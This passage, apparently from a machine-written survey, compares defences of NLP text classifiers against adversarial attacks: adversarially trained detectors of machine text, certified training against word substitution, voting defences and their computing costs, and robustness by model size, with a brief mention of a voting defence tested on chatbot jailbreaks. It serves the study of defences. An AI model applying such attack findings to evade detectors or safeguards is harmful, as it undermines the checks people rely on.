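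Robustness also depends heavily on the attack. GREATER-A still fooled GREATER-D 46% of the time, even though the detector had been trained against it. An average dominated by weaker attacks can therefore hide a strong one that succeeds on nearly half of the texts.

These success rates count only machine-written texts that escape detection. A detector could lower them by labelling more human writing, such as a student's own essay, as machine-written, so a comparison of defences also needs the rate of false alarms.

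Better transfer also takes more computation. Li and colleagues varied the number of queries that GREATER-A could make during training, and raising it from the lowest setting to the highest reduced the success rate of paraphrases from 10.8% to 3.5%. They call the computation needed for training substantial but don't give a figure in hours that an owner could compare with the computation needed to run a vote.

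### Certified training and word substitution

Some researchers train models that can be certified from the network itself, without a vote. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) calculate a limit *M* on how quickly each output of the network can change as each input number changes, and train the network to keep these limits small. If replacing a word moves one input number by 0.2 and the limit is 0.5, the output can't change by more than 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A label is safe if its lead is larger than the combined effect of all the permitted changes.

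This approach avoids classifying many copies. Bouri and Saoud report a certified accuracy of 84.3% on IMDB. They applied the method to LSTMs, CNNs and S4, a type of network that updates a running summary as it processes text.

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a limit *T* on how quickly those rates of change can themselves vary. For a single input that moves by *δ*, the published bound on the change in the output is

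$$|F(x+\delta) - F(x)| \le M|\delta| + \tfrac{1}{2}\,T\,|\delta|^2$$

The second term can't make the certificate stronger, because *M* already limits the rate of change everywhere and *M*|*δ*| is therefore a valid bound by itself. With *T* = 1, the example above gives 0.12 instead of 0.1, a weaker guarantee. The second term would help if the first used the rate of change at the original text, which may be much smaller than *M*. Bouri and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 90.7% on the Yahoo dataset, about 23 points higher than the earlier method. If their certificates use the printed bound, the improvement must come from the extra penalty's effect on the model during training.

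Both methods define the attack as replacing words with near neighbours from a set the defender has chosen. Bouri and Saoud criticise certified defences that assume the attacker will use a known list of synonyms, since an attacker can use other words. Their own certified accuracy has the same limitation, and it doesn't cover inserted words or paraphrases. The 2026 method has been worked out only for LSTMs and CNNs, not for BERT or its successors.

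### When retraining becomes cheaper than voting

The number of texts after which retraining costs less than voting is the extra training time divided by the extra running time per text. RanMASK adds about 0.067 seconds per IMDB review. If adversarial training takes 10 more GPU-hours than the voting method's own training, the break-even point is

$$\frac{10 \times 3{,}600}{0.067} \approx 540{,}000 \text{ texts}$$

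A forum that receives 10,000 posts a day would reach this after 54 days, and a service with Perspective's reported 500 million requests a day would reach it in about a minute and a half. If that service's texts were as long as film reviews, plain BERT would need about 17 graphics cards running around the clock, and voting would need nearly 390 more.

Ten hours is only an example. The next table assumes that normal training takes one hour and uses the training times that Wang and Lin measured for RoBERTa on SST2.

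| Training method | Extra training | Break-even with voting |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 5.3 hours | 285,000 texts |
| FreeLB | 1.6 hours | 86,000 texts |
| TTSO | 0.1 hours | 5,400 texts |

AdvFooler adds only 0.08 milliseconds per review, so it would have to process 450 million reviews before the added time reached 10 GPU-hours. For nearly any owner, the choice between AdvFooler and retraining should therefore depend on how well each protects the classifier.

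The calculation counts retraining only once. If new attacks force the owner to retrain every month, the break-even point becomes 540,000 texts a month, and voting would take less computation for a service that handles fewer. The calculation also does not account for differences in robustness. In experiments by Hoang and colleagues, BERT's accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler was 28.9% with FreeLB and 50.5% with SAFER, so an owner who chose FreeLB to save computation would get a less robust classifier.

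Combining retraining with noise can close that gap with less computation. FreeLB with AdvFooler reached 50.3% on IMDB and 63.2% on AG News, where SAFER reached 46.7%. The combination should run about as fast as AdvFooler alone, since FreeLB adds no running time. An attacker who averages repeated queries could undo part of the gain from the noise, but not the gain from FreeLB.

### Larger models

A larger classifier is not reliably harder to attack. Li and colleagues measured how often paraphrases fooled the base and large versions of several models. Each cell gives the base version first.

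| Model | Parameters | No defence | GREATER-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 12 → 18 million | 63.6% → 97.1% | 35.6% → 43.4% |
| DeBERTa | 86 → 304 million | 23.0% → 51.7% | 4.1% → 10.3% |
| RoBERTa | 125 → 355 million | 81.9% → 30.2% | 15.3% → 5.4% |

The larger RoBERTa was much more robust than the smaller one, but the larger ALBERT and DeBERTa were less robust than their smaller versions, with or without the defence. Retraining with GREATER mattered more than size, since for all three models both retrained versions were harder to fool than either undefended one.

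Wang and Lin likewise found little benefit from size alone. BGE-M3, with 567 million parameters, is about five times as large as BERT, but both kept 6.59% accuracy on SST2 under TextFooler. Under TextBugger, BGE-M3 kept 38.0% and BERT kept 28.1%. The pretraining data may matter as much as the number of parameters. For Bangla, Ahmed and colleagues found that MuRIL, a model pretrained on several Indian languages, was much more robust than models made specifically for Bangla.

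None of these models is large by current standards. Wang and Lin tried two language models from 2024, Llama3-8B and Phi3-3.8B, but left them out of the benchmark because they classified clean texts less accurately than BERT and related models. That was sensible, since retaining most of a low accuracy under attack would mean little. But much stronger language models have appeared since, and the results for small classifiers don't show whether adversarial training would help those models more or less than it helps small ones.

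The evidence on extra computation at inference is also incomplete, since RESTA's vote on a 13-billion-parameter chatbot faced only ready-made jailbreaks.

Computing time is easier to estimate. A model with 8 billion parameters is about 73 times as large as BERT-base. If computation grows in proportion to size, a vote that adds 0.067 seconds per text with BERT would add about 5 seconds with the larger model, and 10 hours of extra training would become 730. The break-even point would stay at about 540,000 texts, because both times grow by the same factor, but a wrong guess about the number of texts would waste much more computing time.

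Separate programs in front of the classifier add relatively less computation as the classifier grows. ATINTER's main rewriter has twice as many parameters as BERT, but fewer than 3% as many as an 8-billion-parameter model. RTD-Guard's discriminator would be about 4% of that model's size. Because RTD-Guard runs the classifier twice, it would roughly double the computation, compared with the fourfold increase for BERT. Both ATINTER and RTD-Guard also work on a model that the owner can reach only through another company's interface.
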